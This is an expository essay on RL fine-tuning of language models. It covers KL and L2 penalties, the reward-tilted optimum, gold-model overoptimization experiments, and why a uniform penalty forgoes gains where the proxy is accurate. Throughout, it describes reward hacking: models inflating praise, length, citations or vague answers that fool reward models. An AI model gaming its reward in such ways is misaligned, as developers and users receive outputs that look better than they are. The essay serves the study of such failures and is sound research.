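# The capability cost of uniform regularization when a proxy is more accurate in some directions than in others

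## Proxy rewards, penalties and the two costs of holding a model back

Developers of large language models usually finish training with reinforcement learning. The model writes responses to prompts, some procedure scores each response, and an algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. Because the score is only a proxy for what the developers want, many of them add a penalty that grows as the model moves away from its starting point. That penalty normally has the same strength for every kind of change, but the score may be reliable for some changes and useless for others. A penalty strong enough to limit the changes that the score wrongly rewards can then also block improvements that it correctly rewards.

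Suppose a developer trains a model to answer arithmetic questions in a pleasant style. A short program compares each answer with the known result, so this part of the score is nearly always right. No such program can check pleasantness, so the developer trains a second network on people's choices between pairs of responses and uses it to score style. Suppose this network wrongly gives a high score to any answer that opens by praising the question. As training continues, the model gets better at arithmetic, but its praise becomes absurd. Raising the penalty reduces the praise, but it also undoes some of the progress in arithmetic, where the score was accurate.

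Real training runs come close to this. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the company DeepSeek-AI trained its reasoning model R1 with a program-checked reward on mathematics, code and logic prompts and a learned reward on general ones. Its engineers saw the learned helpfulness reward rise while the model's results on Codeforces, a programming-contest site, got worse. To address this, they included the preference-based reward in only the last 400 of that training stage's 1,700 steps. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) applies both kinds of reward to the same output. A program verifies the answer, and a second network rewards resemblance to human demonstrations. In three domains, this method matched the accuracy gains of training on verification alone, with less exploitation of the score.

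### Proxies and reward hacking

Training maximises a score called the *proxy reward*. The *true reward* is what the designers want, and nobody can write it down in full. A proxy can be a program, like the arithmetic checker, or a *reward model*, a network trained on human preferences or labels that assigns a number to each response. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this stage of training, recommends programs wherever the task allows them. A program that runs a test returns the same score every time, whereas a reward model is an approximation with errors that optimisation can exploit. Open-ended helpfulness mostly has no such test, so a reward model is useful there.

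*Reward hacking* occurs when optimisation exploits flaws in the proxy, so that the proxy reward rises while the true reward stagnates or falls. *GLM-4.5V and GLM-4.1V-Thinking* (2025), a report on two models that handle images as well as text, describes an example from pilot runs. After more than 500 training iterations, the model answered a counting problem with "a correct number between 0 and 10", and some reward models accepted it. Counting problems have checkable answers, so the fault was in how the answer was checked. A proxy's reliability therefore depends on the scoring procedure as well as on the task.

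The usual safeguard compares the model in training with a *reference model*, the model from which training starts. This is most often a version that already follows instructions. Most implementations as of 2026 measure the difference with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, according to Lambert's *Regularization*, a chapter of a textbook on reinforcement learning from human feedback.

### The objective and its optimum

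Write $\pi(y\mid x)$ for the probability that the trained model gives response $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ for the same probability under the reference model. The divergence between them is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\,\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} .$$

It is zero when the two models behave identically, and it becomes large when the trained model puts much probability on responses that the reference model almost never gives. Developers estimate it by sampling responses from the trained model and averaging the difference between the log-probabilities that the two models assign to them. Training then maximises the proxy reward $r$ minus a multiple of this quantity:

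$$\max_\pi\;\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[r(x,y)\right]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

The subtracted term is the *KL penalty*, and the number $\beta$ is the *penalty strength*. One more unit of divergence is worthwhile only if it adds at least $\beta$ units of proxy reward.

The problem has an exact solution. Dividing the objective by $-\beta$ turns it into a minimisation of the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})-r/\beta$. The reward term can move inside the logarithm, where it multiplies the reference probability by $\exp(r/\beta)$. After rescaling by a constant $Z(x)$ so that the probabilities add up to one, the whole expression is itself a KL divergence, apart from a term that does not depend on $\pi$. A KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when its two arguments are equal, so the best model is

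$$\pi_\star(y\mid x)=\frac{\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)\,\cdot\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}{Z(x)}.$$

Lambert calls this the reward-tilted reference. Each response starts with its probability under the reference model as its weight, and the reward tilts the weights toward higher-scoring responses. The tilt is slight when $\beta$ is large, but a small $\beta$ concentrates nearly all probability on the highest-scoring responses. A response with zero probability under the reference model still has zero probability after tilting, whatever its reward.

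*Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the reference model gives a left-leaning response to a political prompt with probability 0.9 and a neutral one with probability 0.1. The user prefers neutrality, and the reward is 1 for the left-leaning response and 2 for the neutral one. At $\beta=1$ the optimum raises the probability of the neutral response only to 0.23. The same formula gives 0.11 at $\beta=10$, 0.45 at $\beta=0.5$ and more than 0.999 at $\beta=0.1$.

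The formula multiplies the odds between any two responses by $\exp(\Delta r/\beta)$, where $\Delta r$ is the difference in their rewards. In the arithmetic case, suppose that a correct answer scores one point more than a wrong one, and that an answer with praise scores one point more than a plain one. At $\beta=0.25$, training multiplies both the odds of correctness and the odds of praise by about 55, even though the first point came from a reliable program and the second from a faulty network. A penalty of this kind, which applies equally to deviations where the proxy is accurate and where it is not, is a *uniform penalty*.

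The optimum also fixes how much proxy reward training can gain. Solving the formula for $r$ and averaging under each model gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\star}[r]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[r]=\beta\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\star\|\pi_{\text{ref}})+D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\|\pi_\star)\right].$$

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that this sum of the two divergences, known as the Jeffreys divergence, fully characterises the improvement. Earlier work had only upper bounds. In the political example, the divergences are 0.073 and 0.059, so the average reward rises by their sum, 0.132, from 1.10 to 1.23. When $r$ is a proxy, the equation gives the gain in proxy reward but not how much of that gain is real.

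### The quadratic penalty

A simpler penalty expresses the same idea and makes the algebra easier. Let $\delta$ be the change in the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and charge for its squared length. For small changes the proxy reward rises roughly in proportion to its slope $g$, so training maximises

$$g\cdot\delta-\frac{\lambda}{2}\,\|\delta\|^2,\qquad\text{with the solution}\qquad \delta=\frac{g}{\lambda}.$$

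This is the L2 penalty, and $\lambda$ corresponds to $\beta$. Doubling $\lambda$ halves the movement along every axis. Each axis is a simple example of a *direction*, a way behaviour can change. In other settings, a direction may be a change in some feature of the responses, such as their length, or a change in behaviour on one domain of tasks.

Near the reference model, the KL divergence is approximately quadratic, like the L2 penalty. It is close to $\tfrac12\,\delta^{\top}F\,\delta$, where $F$ is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly response probabilities react to each change in the weights. *On the Convergence of Self-Improving Online LLM Alignment* (2026) relies on the identity behind this approximation, that the matrix of second derivatives of a KL penalty is the Fisher matrix. The L2 penalty therefore penalizes changes in the weights and the KL penalty penalizes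 changes in behaviour, but neither includes an estimate of where the proxy is accurate.

### Measuring hacking with a gold reward model

An experimenter needs the true reward to detect reward hacking, but collecting enough human judgements is expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the humans with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters and defined its output as the true reward. A language model wrote 100,000 pairs of responses, each pair to the same prompt, and the response with the higher gold score was labelled as preferred. The researchers trained smaller proxy reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels. They then optimised a language model against a proxy alone and scored its responses with both the proxy and the gold model. The gold score rose at first and later fell while the proxy score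 kept rising, and the gap between the two measures the hacking.

The method is still in use, and the pattern recurs with other kinds of proxy. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes training on medical tasks in which the proxy was a rubric, a list of criteria for a good response. Proxy and gold scores rose together until about step 240, when gold peaked at 31.2%. By step 600 the proxy had reached 72% and gold had fallen below its peak. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026), the gold score flattened instead of falling. When both rewards were put on a common scale, between 41% and 66% of the proxy gain at the end of training had no matching gain in the gold reward.

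A gold model has to be better than the proxy it judges. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) therefore switched to a more capable gold model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Nano, for its experiments with larger language models and proxies. Even a good gold model is only a stand-in for what people intend, and Gao and colleagues point out that their set-up cannot detect any mismatch between the labels and that intent. They also warn that reward models may be correlated with one another. If the proxy and gold models both overrate praise, both rewards rise and the experiment records an improvement. The rent-seeking study by Wang and colleagues therefore averaged two gold models and checked the result against two language-model judges from an unrelated family. The judges agreed with the gold reward on 85% and 86% of pairs, which is decent support for large effects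 but weak support for small ones.

### Alignment tax and forgone gain

Holding a model back has drawbacks, which the literature describes in loose terms. LessWrong's *Alignment Tax* entry defines the tax as the extra cost of building an aligned system rather than an unaligned one, including developer time, computing power and lost performance. That definition covers two distinct kinds of performance loss.

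One is capability that the model had before alignment training and lost through it. *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* calls this a performance tax: the unaligned model scores Z on some capability and the aligned one scores less. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, write it as a difference between two benchmark results,

$$\Delta_{\text{tax}}=\Phi(\theta_{\text{pre}})-\Phi(\theta_{\text{safe}}),$$

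where $\Phi$ is the score on a suite of general tests and the two arguments are the model's weights before and after safety training. *Alignment tax* has this narrow meaning from here on.

In *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023) trained OpenLLaMA-3B, a model with 3 billion parameters, to be more helpful and harmless, and measured the alignment tax along the way. As the model's reward rose, its translation and reading comprehension kept getting worse, while its common-sense question answering improved for a time and then declined. Lambert reports a finding by Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal that the loss of old abilities closely follows the KL divergence between the original and the trained model, with a squared correlation of 0.96. A penalty that keeps the trained model near the original should therefore limit this loss.

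The other loss is the *forgone gain*, the improvement in true reward that a penalty prevents even though the proxy correctly rewarded it. Comparing the model before and after training cannot reveal this loss. Suppose the arithmetic model starts at 60% correct, could have reached 90% on the program-checked reward, and stops at 75% because the developer raised the penalty to limit the praise. The formula for the alignment tax gives minus 15 points on arithmetic, which indicates an improvement, but the forgone gain is the 15 points between 75% and 90%.

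In the political example, the reward equals the user's true utility, so there is nothing to hack and the full loss from the penalty is visible. Average utility could have risen from 1.10 to 2.00, but at $\beta=1$ it rises only to 1.23, about 15% of the possible gain. The reward-shaping proposal of Wang and colleagues raises it to 1.69 by increasing the difference between the two responses' rewards from 1 to 3. With only two responses, this is equivalent to cutting $\beta$ to a third for this prompt. They limit the increase because a very large divergence from the reference model risks hacking and incoherent text.

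Changing the penalty strength generally moves the two costs in opposite directions. Lin and colleagues tried L1 and L2 penalties on the weights, early stopping and several other restraints. These reduced both the alignment tax and the reward that training achieved. The drop in reward is only an upper limit on the forgone gain, since some of the missing reward may have come from reward hacking rather than real improvement.

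Some developers already adjust the penalty to the kind of reward, but only for a whole training run. Lambert's lecture *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets* notes that checkable rewards are much less prone to hacking than reward models, so the KL penalty is playing a smaller role. The developers of GLM-5 removed the penalty to speed up improvement, and Lambert's team set $\beta$ to zero for a model that works in a computer terminal. In a run that mixes checked arithmetic with badly scored style, developers can't remove the penalty for the arithmetic alone, because a single $\beta$ applies to both.

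The argument against a uniform penalty is mainly about the forgone gain. Sun and colleagues make a version of it for the alignment tax, objecting that a KL penalty shrinks the whole update without singling out the components that damage existing abilities. But a developer can see that damage on a benchmark and repair some of it by other means, such as mixing general data back into training. Forgone gain doesn't show up in a before-and-after test, and raising $\beta$, the usual remedy for reward hacking, increases it.

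## What it means for a proxy to be accurate in one direction and not in another

The arithmetic tutor's score was reliable about correctness and unreliable about praise. To make that comparison exact, take a small step of length $t$ in the model's weights along a unit vector $v$. If $g$ is the slope of the expected proxy reward, as before, and $g^\star$ is the slope of the expected true reward, the step changes the two rewards by about

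$$t\,(g\cdot v)\qquad\text{and}\qquad t\,(g^\star\cdot v).$$

At the level of model parameters, the proxy is accurate in direction $v$ when these numbers agree. But nobody can compute $g^\star$, and a single axis among billions of weights rarely means anything to a person, so most authors define directions at some other level.

### Features, responses, tokens and domains

Work on planning and robotics mostly treats a direction as a feature of an outcome. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) writes the proxy as $\tilde w^{\top}\phi(\xi)$, where $\xi$ is a course of action, $\phi(\xi)$ lists its features and $\tilde w$ holds one weight per feature. The proxy is accurate in a direction if its weight on that feature matches the true one. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, look for directions inside the reward model. They feed it pairs of answers that differ in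 one respect, such as a verbose and a concise version of the same solution. They average the network's internal activations over each group, here the verbose answers and the concise ones, and take the difference between the averages as the direction. Removing the activations' component along that direction reduced the biases about length and hedging. The method did not work well for sycophancy, so a feature that people can name need not correspond to a single direction in the network.

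For single responses, a direction is a shift of probability from one response to another, and the proxy is accurate in that direction when it gets the difference between their rewards right, so adding the same constant to every reward changes nothing. Errors at the top of the reward range matter most, because the exponential tilt moves probability there. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) shows that a proxy with errors among the best responses can look acceptable at a small KL divergence and then have its win rate collapse as the divergence grows.

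Directions can also be defined more finely by treating each token, a word or piece of a word, as a separate action. In *From r to Q* (2024), the state is the text so far, so a direction is a shift in the probability of one next token after a given text. Lambert explains in his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) that reward models score the entire response rather than each token, and that some common algorithms give every token the same credit.

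Task domains are the coarsest level at which to compare a proxy's accuracy. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested over 100 reward models on 1,865 prompts in six domains. In most domains, the reward model had to score the one correct response above three incorrect ones, so guessing would succeed 25% of the time. The best model overall, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, scored 98.4 on telling on-topic answers from off-topic ones but only 66.3 on precise instructions such as "Answer without the letter u".

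### Accuracy at one level does not carry over to another

Fein and colleagues tested the same Skywork model and four others for bias. They added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" to the start of some answers without changing the content. All five models preferred an unhedged wrong answer to a hedged wrong one. When the hedge came before the correct answer, the models' accuracy dropped by 22.6% on average. A developer who looked only at the domain scores would conclude that the Skywork model was reliable on factual questions and miss an error that affects every domain.

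A reward can also be accurate for a whole response but not for its individual tokens. Suppose a program checks whether a model has put its request to a software tool between the right tags. The program's verdict on the response is exact but depends only on the tags. If training spreads the credit evenly, most of it goes to tokens that didn't affect the verdict. *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* (2026) finds that this gets worse as the number of rewards grows, since every token receives the sum of all of them. Assigning each reward to its relevant tokens helped most on instruction-following prompts with five to thirteen separate constraints, where it added 2.4 and 3.2 points on a test with unfamiliar constraints.

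Malik and colleagues found a similar gap between benchmark accuracy and usefulness in training. Across 113 reward models, benchmark scores correlated at 0.87 with results when the reward model only picked the best of 16 ready-made responses. In reinforcement learning with 17 reward models, the score was much less informative. Reward models scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 gave similarly good results, while some top scorers did badly because they were built from a different base model than the one being trained. So anyone who calls a proxy "accurate on mathematics" needs to specify which responses it was accurate about.

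### Flat, noisy and confidently wrong

A proxy can fail in a direction in three ways, and they call for different remedies.

The proxy is *flat* in the direction $v$ if $g\cdot v$ is near zero although $g^\star\cdot v$ is not. Suppose the tutor's score covers correctness and style but not whether a pupil can follow the working. Making the working clearer or more muddled then doesn't change the score.

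A proxy is *noisy* in a direction if it responds to changes in that direction but the estimate of its slope is uncertain. For example, the people who labelled the tutor's answers may have seen only a few pairs in which one answer contained a joke. The reward model will still assign jokes some value, but another sample of labels could have produced a very different one. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) measured this by training ten reward models independently and having them score the same prompt-response pairs. The scores varied substantially, and not just because some models gave higher scores overall.

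Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, make the dependence on data precise for rewards that are linear in known features. Let $\hat\theta$ be the estimated weights, $\theta^\star$ the true ones, $d$ the number of features and $n$ the number of comparisons. With probability at least $1-p$,

$$\|\hat\theta-\theta^\star\|_{\Sigma}\;\le\; C\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/p)}{n}},$$

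where $C$ is a constant. The matrix $\Sigma$ averages the squared feature differences between the compared responses, together with their cross-products, and the norm weights each error by it. If the features vary independently in the data, the bound for a single feature is the right-hand side divided by the typical difference in that feature. Suppose the compared answers typically differ by 1 in length and by 0.1 in humour, on some common scale. The bound on the humour weight is then ten times as wide. If no pair ever differed in humour, there is no bound at all. Zhu and colleagues also construct a case with four possible responses in which choosing the one with the highest estimated reward loses at least 0.1 on average, however many comparisons the data contain.

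A proxy is *confidently wrong* in a direction if its score changes steeply, with little uncertainty, while the true reward stays the same or moves the other way. The tutor's praise is one example. Fein and colleagues found another, length, by comparing correct answers to school mathematics problems, about 171 words long, with padded versions of about 477 words. An older reward model preferred the padded versions. Several newer ones, trained on data curated to remove that preference, had the opposite fault and could prefer a concise wrong answer to a long correct one.

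*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) has a simple formula for such errors,

$$r=\alpha\,q+(1-\alpha)\,s,$$

where $q$ is true acceptability and $s$ is a spurious feature that the preference data happened to reward. With $\alpha=0.8$, a change that lowers $q$ by 0.1 still raises the proxy if it raises $s$ by more than 0.4. The proxy is mostly right, yet training will take every such trade it can find. None of this requires the model to move far from where it started. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a proxy can already have a large error near the starting model.

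An uncertainty estimate is good at detecting noise. The usual estimate is the disagreement within a *reward model ensemble*, a set of reward models trained separately. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023) describes a small simulated environment in which single networks gave spuriously high rewards to situations outside their training data. An ensemble of five lowered those rewards, and new agents trained on the ensemble's reward did at least as well as the agents that had gathered the data. Disagreement can't reveal a flat direction if every model ignores the same attribute, because they all give it zero weight. It is also poor at detecting confident errors. If the labellers liked praise, more labels from them only make the models agree more closely on the wrong value. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) found that reward models that share a pretrained network also tend to overrate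 the same outputs.

### What happens to the attributes a proxy omits

A flat direction might seem harmless, because the proxy offers no reason to move along it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, show why it usually isn't. Their model describes the world by $L$ attributes and makes these assumptions:

- True utility $U$ is continuous and strictly increasing in every attribute.
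- Resources are limited. A state is feasible only if $C(s)\le 0$, where the cost function $C$ is continuous and also rises with every attribute.
- Each attribute has a lower bound.
- The proxy is fixed, depends on only $J<L$ of the attributes, and is continuous and strictly increasing in those.
- The optimiser eventually pushes the proxy as high as it can go, by any route.

If the process settles at some state, every omitted attribute is at its lower bound there. Suppose an omitted attribute were above its lower bound. Lowering it slightly would leave the proxy unchanged and free some resources, which the optimiser could use to increase an attribute the proxy includes. That would raise the proxy, so the process had not reached the proxy's maximum.

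Whether this hurts depends on the trade-offs. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define the *sensitivity* of an attribute as the utility gained per unit of resource spent on it, $\frac{\partial U}{\partial s_i}\big/\frac{\partial C}{\partial s_i}$. With diminishing returns, sensitivity falls toward zero as the attribute grows. If this holds for every attribute, utility and cost are both sums of separate terms for each attribute, and marginal cost stays bounded away from zero, then true utility ends up below any chosen level, provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough.

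Their example is a system that recommends content. Utility is the sum of advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being. Each attribute uses resources equal to its square, and the total is capped at 100. The proxy counts only revenue and engagement. Suppose no attribute can fall below zero and the system starts with 1 unit each of revenue and engagement and 7 each of diversity and well-being, for a utility of 16. Shifting resources from the omitted pair to the counted pair raises utility at first, because a unit of resource adds 0.5 to utility when spent on revenue and only about 0.07 when spent on diversity. If the system shifts resources evenly, utility peaks at 20, with 5 units of each attribute. The proxy then keeps rising, from 10 to about 14.1, while diversity and well-being fall to zero and utility falls to about 14.1.

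In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth objects that the general theorem depends on those low minimums and so doesn't establish that utility falls in any actual case. In Neth's two-feature example, maximising one feature ends at a utility of about 4.25, which is a loss for someone who started at $\langle 3,3\rangle$, with utility 6, but a small gain for someone who started at $\langle 2,2\rangle$. Neth also notes that the theorem excludes any utility function with a floor, although proxies can do harm even when there is a limit to how bad things can get. Neth's proposed replacement, Actual Balance, requires that some omitted feature is above its minimum today and that every feasible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than today's. When both hold, optimising the proxy eventually makes things worse than they are today. This condition is easier to check against a real case, but it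 still doesn't show how soon the loss arrives.

Language models also have at least one limited resource, the length of a response. *Better Call Reward* (2026) trained a legal reasoning model on a proxy that scored surface features such as citations and legalese. The model increased these features until its responses reached the length limit. Over the second half of training, the proxy averaged 1.02 and the true reward averaged 0.03. Unlike in the recommender example, the true reward did not fall, but almost none of the effort went into raising it.

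Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's simplest remedy is to hold the omitted attributes constant. If the proxy equals $U$ with those attributes fixed at their starting values, every gain in the proxy is an equal gain in utility. This is safe, but it can sacrifice a lot of achievable utility. In the recommender example, the two omitted attributes already use 98 of the 100 units, so nothing can improve and utility stays at 16, although 20 was achievable.

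### How a penalty supplies the missing curvature

A penalty is a softer way to hold attributes in place. Let $h_i$ be the proxy's own curvature along axis $i$, meaning how quickly its slope declines as the model moves. With the L2 penalty, training maximises

$$\sum_i\Big(g_i\delta_i-\tfrac12 h_i\delta_i^2-\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\delta_i^2\Big),\qquad\text{so}\qquad \delta_i=\frac{g_i}{h_i+\lambda}.$$

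The proxy's curvature in a direction limits how far the model moves, even without regularization. Without curvature, even a small accidental slope can move the model any distance unless $\lambda$ limits the movement. Suppose the tutor's score has slope 1 and curvature 1 for correctness, and slope 0.01 and no curvature for muddled working.

| Penalty $\lambda$ | Movement toward correctness | Movement toward muddle |
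|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | unlimited |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.01 |

A light penalty helps a lot here with little loss, but a heavy one halves the progress on correctness to remove confusion that was already small. The penalty is much less effective in a direction where the proxy is confidently wrong, such as praise.

Zhu and colleagues use the same device in estimation, adding $\lambda$ to the diagonal of $\Sigma$ so that their bound exists even for features on which the compared responses never differed. For such a feature, however, the bound never drops below a multiple of the limit they assumed for the weights. The added curvature stabilizes the calculation but adds no information about what people want.

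### Inverse Reward Design

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposed an early method that is cautious only in some directions. In its example, an engineer, Alice, programs a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She tests it on dirt and grass, and it never occurs to her that the robot might meet lava. Her reward function neither rewards nor penalizes driving over lava, so a robot that follows it literally will drive straight through.

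The method treats the reward function as evidence about what Alice wants, gathered in the environment where she tested it. A proxy with weights $\tilde w$ is likely to the extent that it produces good behaviour there by the true weights $w^\star$:

$$P(\tilde w\mid w^\star)\;\propto\;\exp\!\big(\kappa\,w^{\star\top}\tilde\phi\big).$$

Here $\tilde\phi$ is the vector of average features of the behaviour that $\tilde w$ produces in the test environment, and $\kappa$ measures Alice's competence as a designer. Bayes' rule turns this into a probability distribution over the true weights. Since the test environment had no lava, the lava entry of $\tilde\phi$ is zero whatever proxy Alice might have chosen, and the lava weight drops out of the formula. The robot's uncertainty about lava therefore does not change, while its uncertainty about dirt and grass shrinks.

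The robot samples a set of plausible weights from the distribution and picks the route with the highest worst-case reward across them. Plausible weights roughly agree about dirt and grass, so caution sacrifices little reward there. Some of them penalize lava heavily, so the robot goes around it. Worst-case planning also needs a reference point, because the zero of a reward scale is arbitrary. Using the average features from the test environment as that point worked best, so Alice's tests play a role similar to a reference model's.

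In simulations where lava covered 5% of the new terrain, this robot entered the lava less often than the literal one. It also coped with a form of reward hacking in which two sensors that had always agreed in testing later disagreed. It headed for the target on which both still agreed. In a harder version, the robot had no lava feature, only 50 raw measurements per cell. The method still helped, but much less when Alice's reward relied on a classifier that could mistake lava for the target.

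So uncertainty can reveal a flat direction if it is about what the designer tested rather than how much several trained models disagree. The drawback is that the robot avoids everything untested, including, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge, "a giant pot of gold". They also assume that rewards are linear and that designers' mistakes are not systematic. If Alice had tested the robot near lava and mistakenly rewarded it for driving in, the method would have treated her reward as evidence that she wanted it there.

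## Why an equal penalty loses more than it must

Inverse Reward Design kept a robot off the lava without making it timid on dirt and grass. A uniform penalty can't do the same for a language model. The argument that it wastes true reward runs as follows:

1. A proxy is more accurate in some directions than in others.
2. A uniform penalty charges the same price for movement in every direction.
3. The developer sets a single strength, which has to serve the accurate and the inaccurate directions at once.
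4. The compromise therefore blocks some gains that a penalty weighted by accuracy would have kept.

Zhu and colleagues' bound already supports the first premise, because it widens for features in which the compared answers differ little. *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2026) concerns learning from a fixed set of recorded decisions. Its method uses a confidence region that is uneven in the same way, narrow in directions the data cover well and wide in the others.

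The penalty is the same for correctness and praise because one $\beta$ in the formula for the optimum multiplied the tutor's odds of both by the same factor. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* adds that as the penalty weakens, the spurious part of a reward can become the main influence on which responses training favours. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that a stronger penalty confines the model to a smaller region around the reference, but that training inside that region still maximises the same faulty proxy.

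A single penalty strength often also has to serve more than one purpose. *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026) lists two purposes for $\beta$, preserving the reference model's knowledge and limiting reward hacking, and the best value for one may not be the best for the other. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, argue that the usual KL penalty restricts the model too much and propose a different penalty.

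The conclusion is true almost by definition. A weighted penalty with equal weights is a uniform penalty, so the best weighted penalty is never worse than a uniform one. The open questions are how much better it can be and whether a developer can find good weights.

### A quadratic example

Suppose the arithmetic tutor can change in two ways, in correctness and in the clarity of its working.

The proxy is exact for correctness. The best behaviour lies at a distance $a$ from the reference model, and both rewards fall away from that point with curvature $h$. The proxy's slope at the reference model is then $ha$, so with an L2 penalty training stops at $\delta=ha/(h+\lambda)$. That is short of the optimum by $a\lambda/(h+\lambda)$, so the penalty leaves a loss of

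$$\tfrac12\,h a^2\left(\frac{\lambda}{h+\lambda}\right)^2 .$$

For clarity, the reference model is already at its best, and a move of $\delta$ in either direction costs $\tfrac12 h\delta^2$ of true reward. The proxy has no such curvature. It is flat except for a false slope $b$, which mildly rewards muddle. Training moves the model by $b/\lambda$, for a loss of

$$\tfrac12\,\frac{h b^2}{\lambda^2}.$$

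A stronger penalty raises the loss on correctness and lowers the loss on clarity. With $h=1$, $a=2$ and $b=1$, the losses are:

| Penalty $\lambda$ | Loss on correctness | Loss on clarity | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.22 | 2.00 | 2.22 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 1.336 | 0.65 | 0.28 | 0.93 |
| 4 | 1.28 | 0.03 | 1.31 |
| no training | 2.00 | 0 | 2.00 |

The best single penalty, about 1.34, reduces the loss from its initial 2.0 to 0.93. Most of the remaining loss, 0.65, comes from improvement the penalty prevented in a direction where the proxy was exactly right. With a penalty below about 0.53, the harm from the muddle outweighs the benefit of the extra correctness, and the tutor ends up worse than before training.

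If the developer instead sets the penalties separately, at 0.05 for correctness and 10 for clarity, the total loss drops to about 0.01, and more extreme settings bring it as close to zero as the developer likes. The example favors weighting because the proxy is perfect in one direction and the developer knows which one. But it shows that the loss from a uniform penalty can be large even when the developer has chosen the best value for it.

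### The same loss under a risk budget

Developers usually have an estimate of the true reward's slope in each direction and some idea of the estimate's error, but they seldom know that a proxy is exact or worthless in a given direction. Let $m$ be the vector of expected slopes of the true reward, given everything the developer knows, and let $\Sigma$ be the covariance matrix of the errors in those slopes. The diagonal entries of $\Sigma$ are the error variances for each direction, and the other entries are the covariances between errors in different directions. A move $\delta$ has an expected gain of $m^\top\delta$, with variance $\delta^\top\Sigma\,\delta$.

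Suppose the developer will accept a standard deviation of at most $\rho$. The task is then to maximise $m^\top\delta$ subject to $\delta^\top\Sigma\,\delta\le\rho^2$. At the optimum, the slope of the gain is proportional to the slope of the risk, so $m\propto\Sigma\,\delta$, and the best move is

$$\delta\;\propto\;\Sigma^{-1}m .$$

If the errors are independent, this divides each expected slope by its error variance. An L2 penalty moves the model in proportion to $m$ itself. (A KL penalty is not literally equal across the weights, because the Fisher matrix scales it.) When both moves use up the whole risk budget, their expected gains are

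$$\rho\,\sqrt{m^\top\Sigma^{-1}m}\qquad\text{for the weighted move and}\qquad \rho\,\frac{m^\top m}{\sqrt{m^\top\Sigma\, m}}\qquad\text{for the uniform one.}$$

The uniform move therefore earns the fraction

$$\frac{m^\top m}{\sqrt{(m^\top\Sigma\, m)(m^\top\Sigma^{-1}m)}}$$

of what the same risk could have bought.

Suppose two directions have equal expected slopes, $m=(1,1)$, and independent errors. If the error variances are 1 and 4, the uniform move achieves $2/\sqrt{5\times1.25}=0.80$ of the weighted move's expected gain at the same budget. If they are 1 and 100, it achieves only 0.20. The uniform move goes equally far in both directions, so in the second case 99% of its variance comes from the less reliable one. With a budget of $\rho=1$, it can move only 0.10 in each direction, while the weighted move goes 0.995 in the reliable direction and 0.01 in the other.

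A result from 1940s mathematics, Kantorovich's inequality, limits how bad this can get. If $\kappa$ is the ratio of the largest to the smallest error variance, the fraction is at least

$$\frac{2\sqrt{\kappa}}{1+\kappa}.$$

With two directions, equal slopes are the worst case, and both examples reach the bound exactly. If the doubtful direction had a tenth of the reliable one's expected slope, the uniform move would keep 71% of the gain at variances of 1 and 100, instead of the 20% it keeps with equal slopes. But a single inaccurate direction can cause a large loss even when many others are accurate. With ten equal slopes, nine variances of 1 and one of 100, the uniform move keeps only 32%. When the errors are independent and all the variances are equal, the fraction is 1 and weighting adds no gain.

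The mathematics comes from portfolio theory, where $m$ holds the expected returns of assets and $\Sigma$ the covariance of those returns. Dalmeyer and Gebbie (2021), in *Geometric insights into robust portfolio construction*, use the inequality to bound the angle between the vector of expected returns and the best portfolio. Investors have to estimate $\Sigma$, and inverting a badly conditioned estimate can push the portfolio in a wrong direction. Dalmeyer and Gebbie therefore recommend adjusting the matrix to pull the portfolio back toward the expected returns. In the terms used here, that means weighting less heavily and moving back toward the uniform move.

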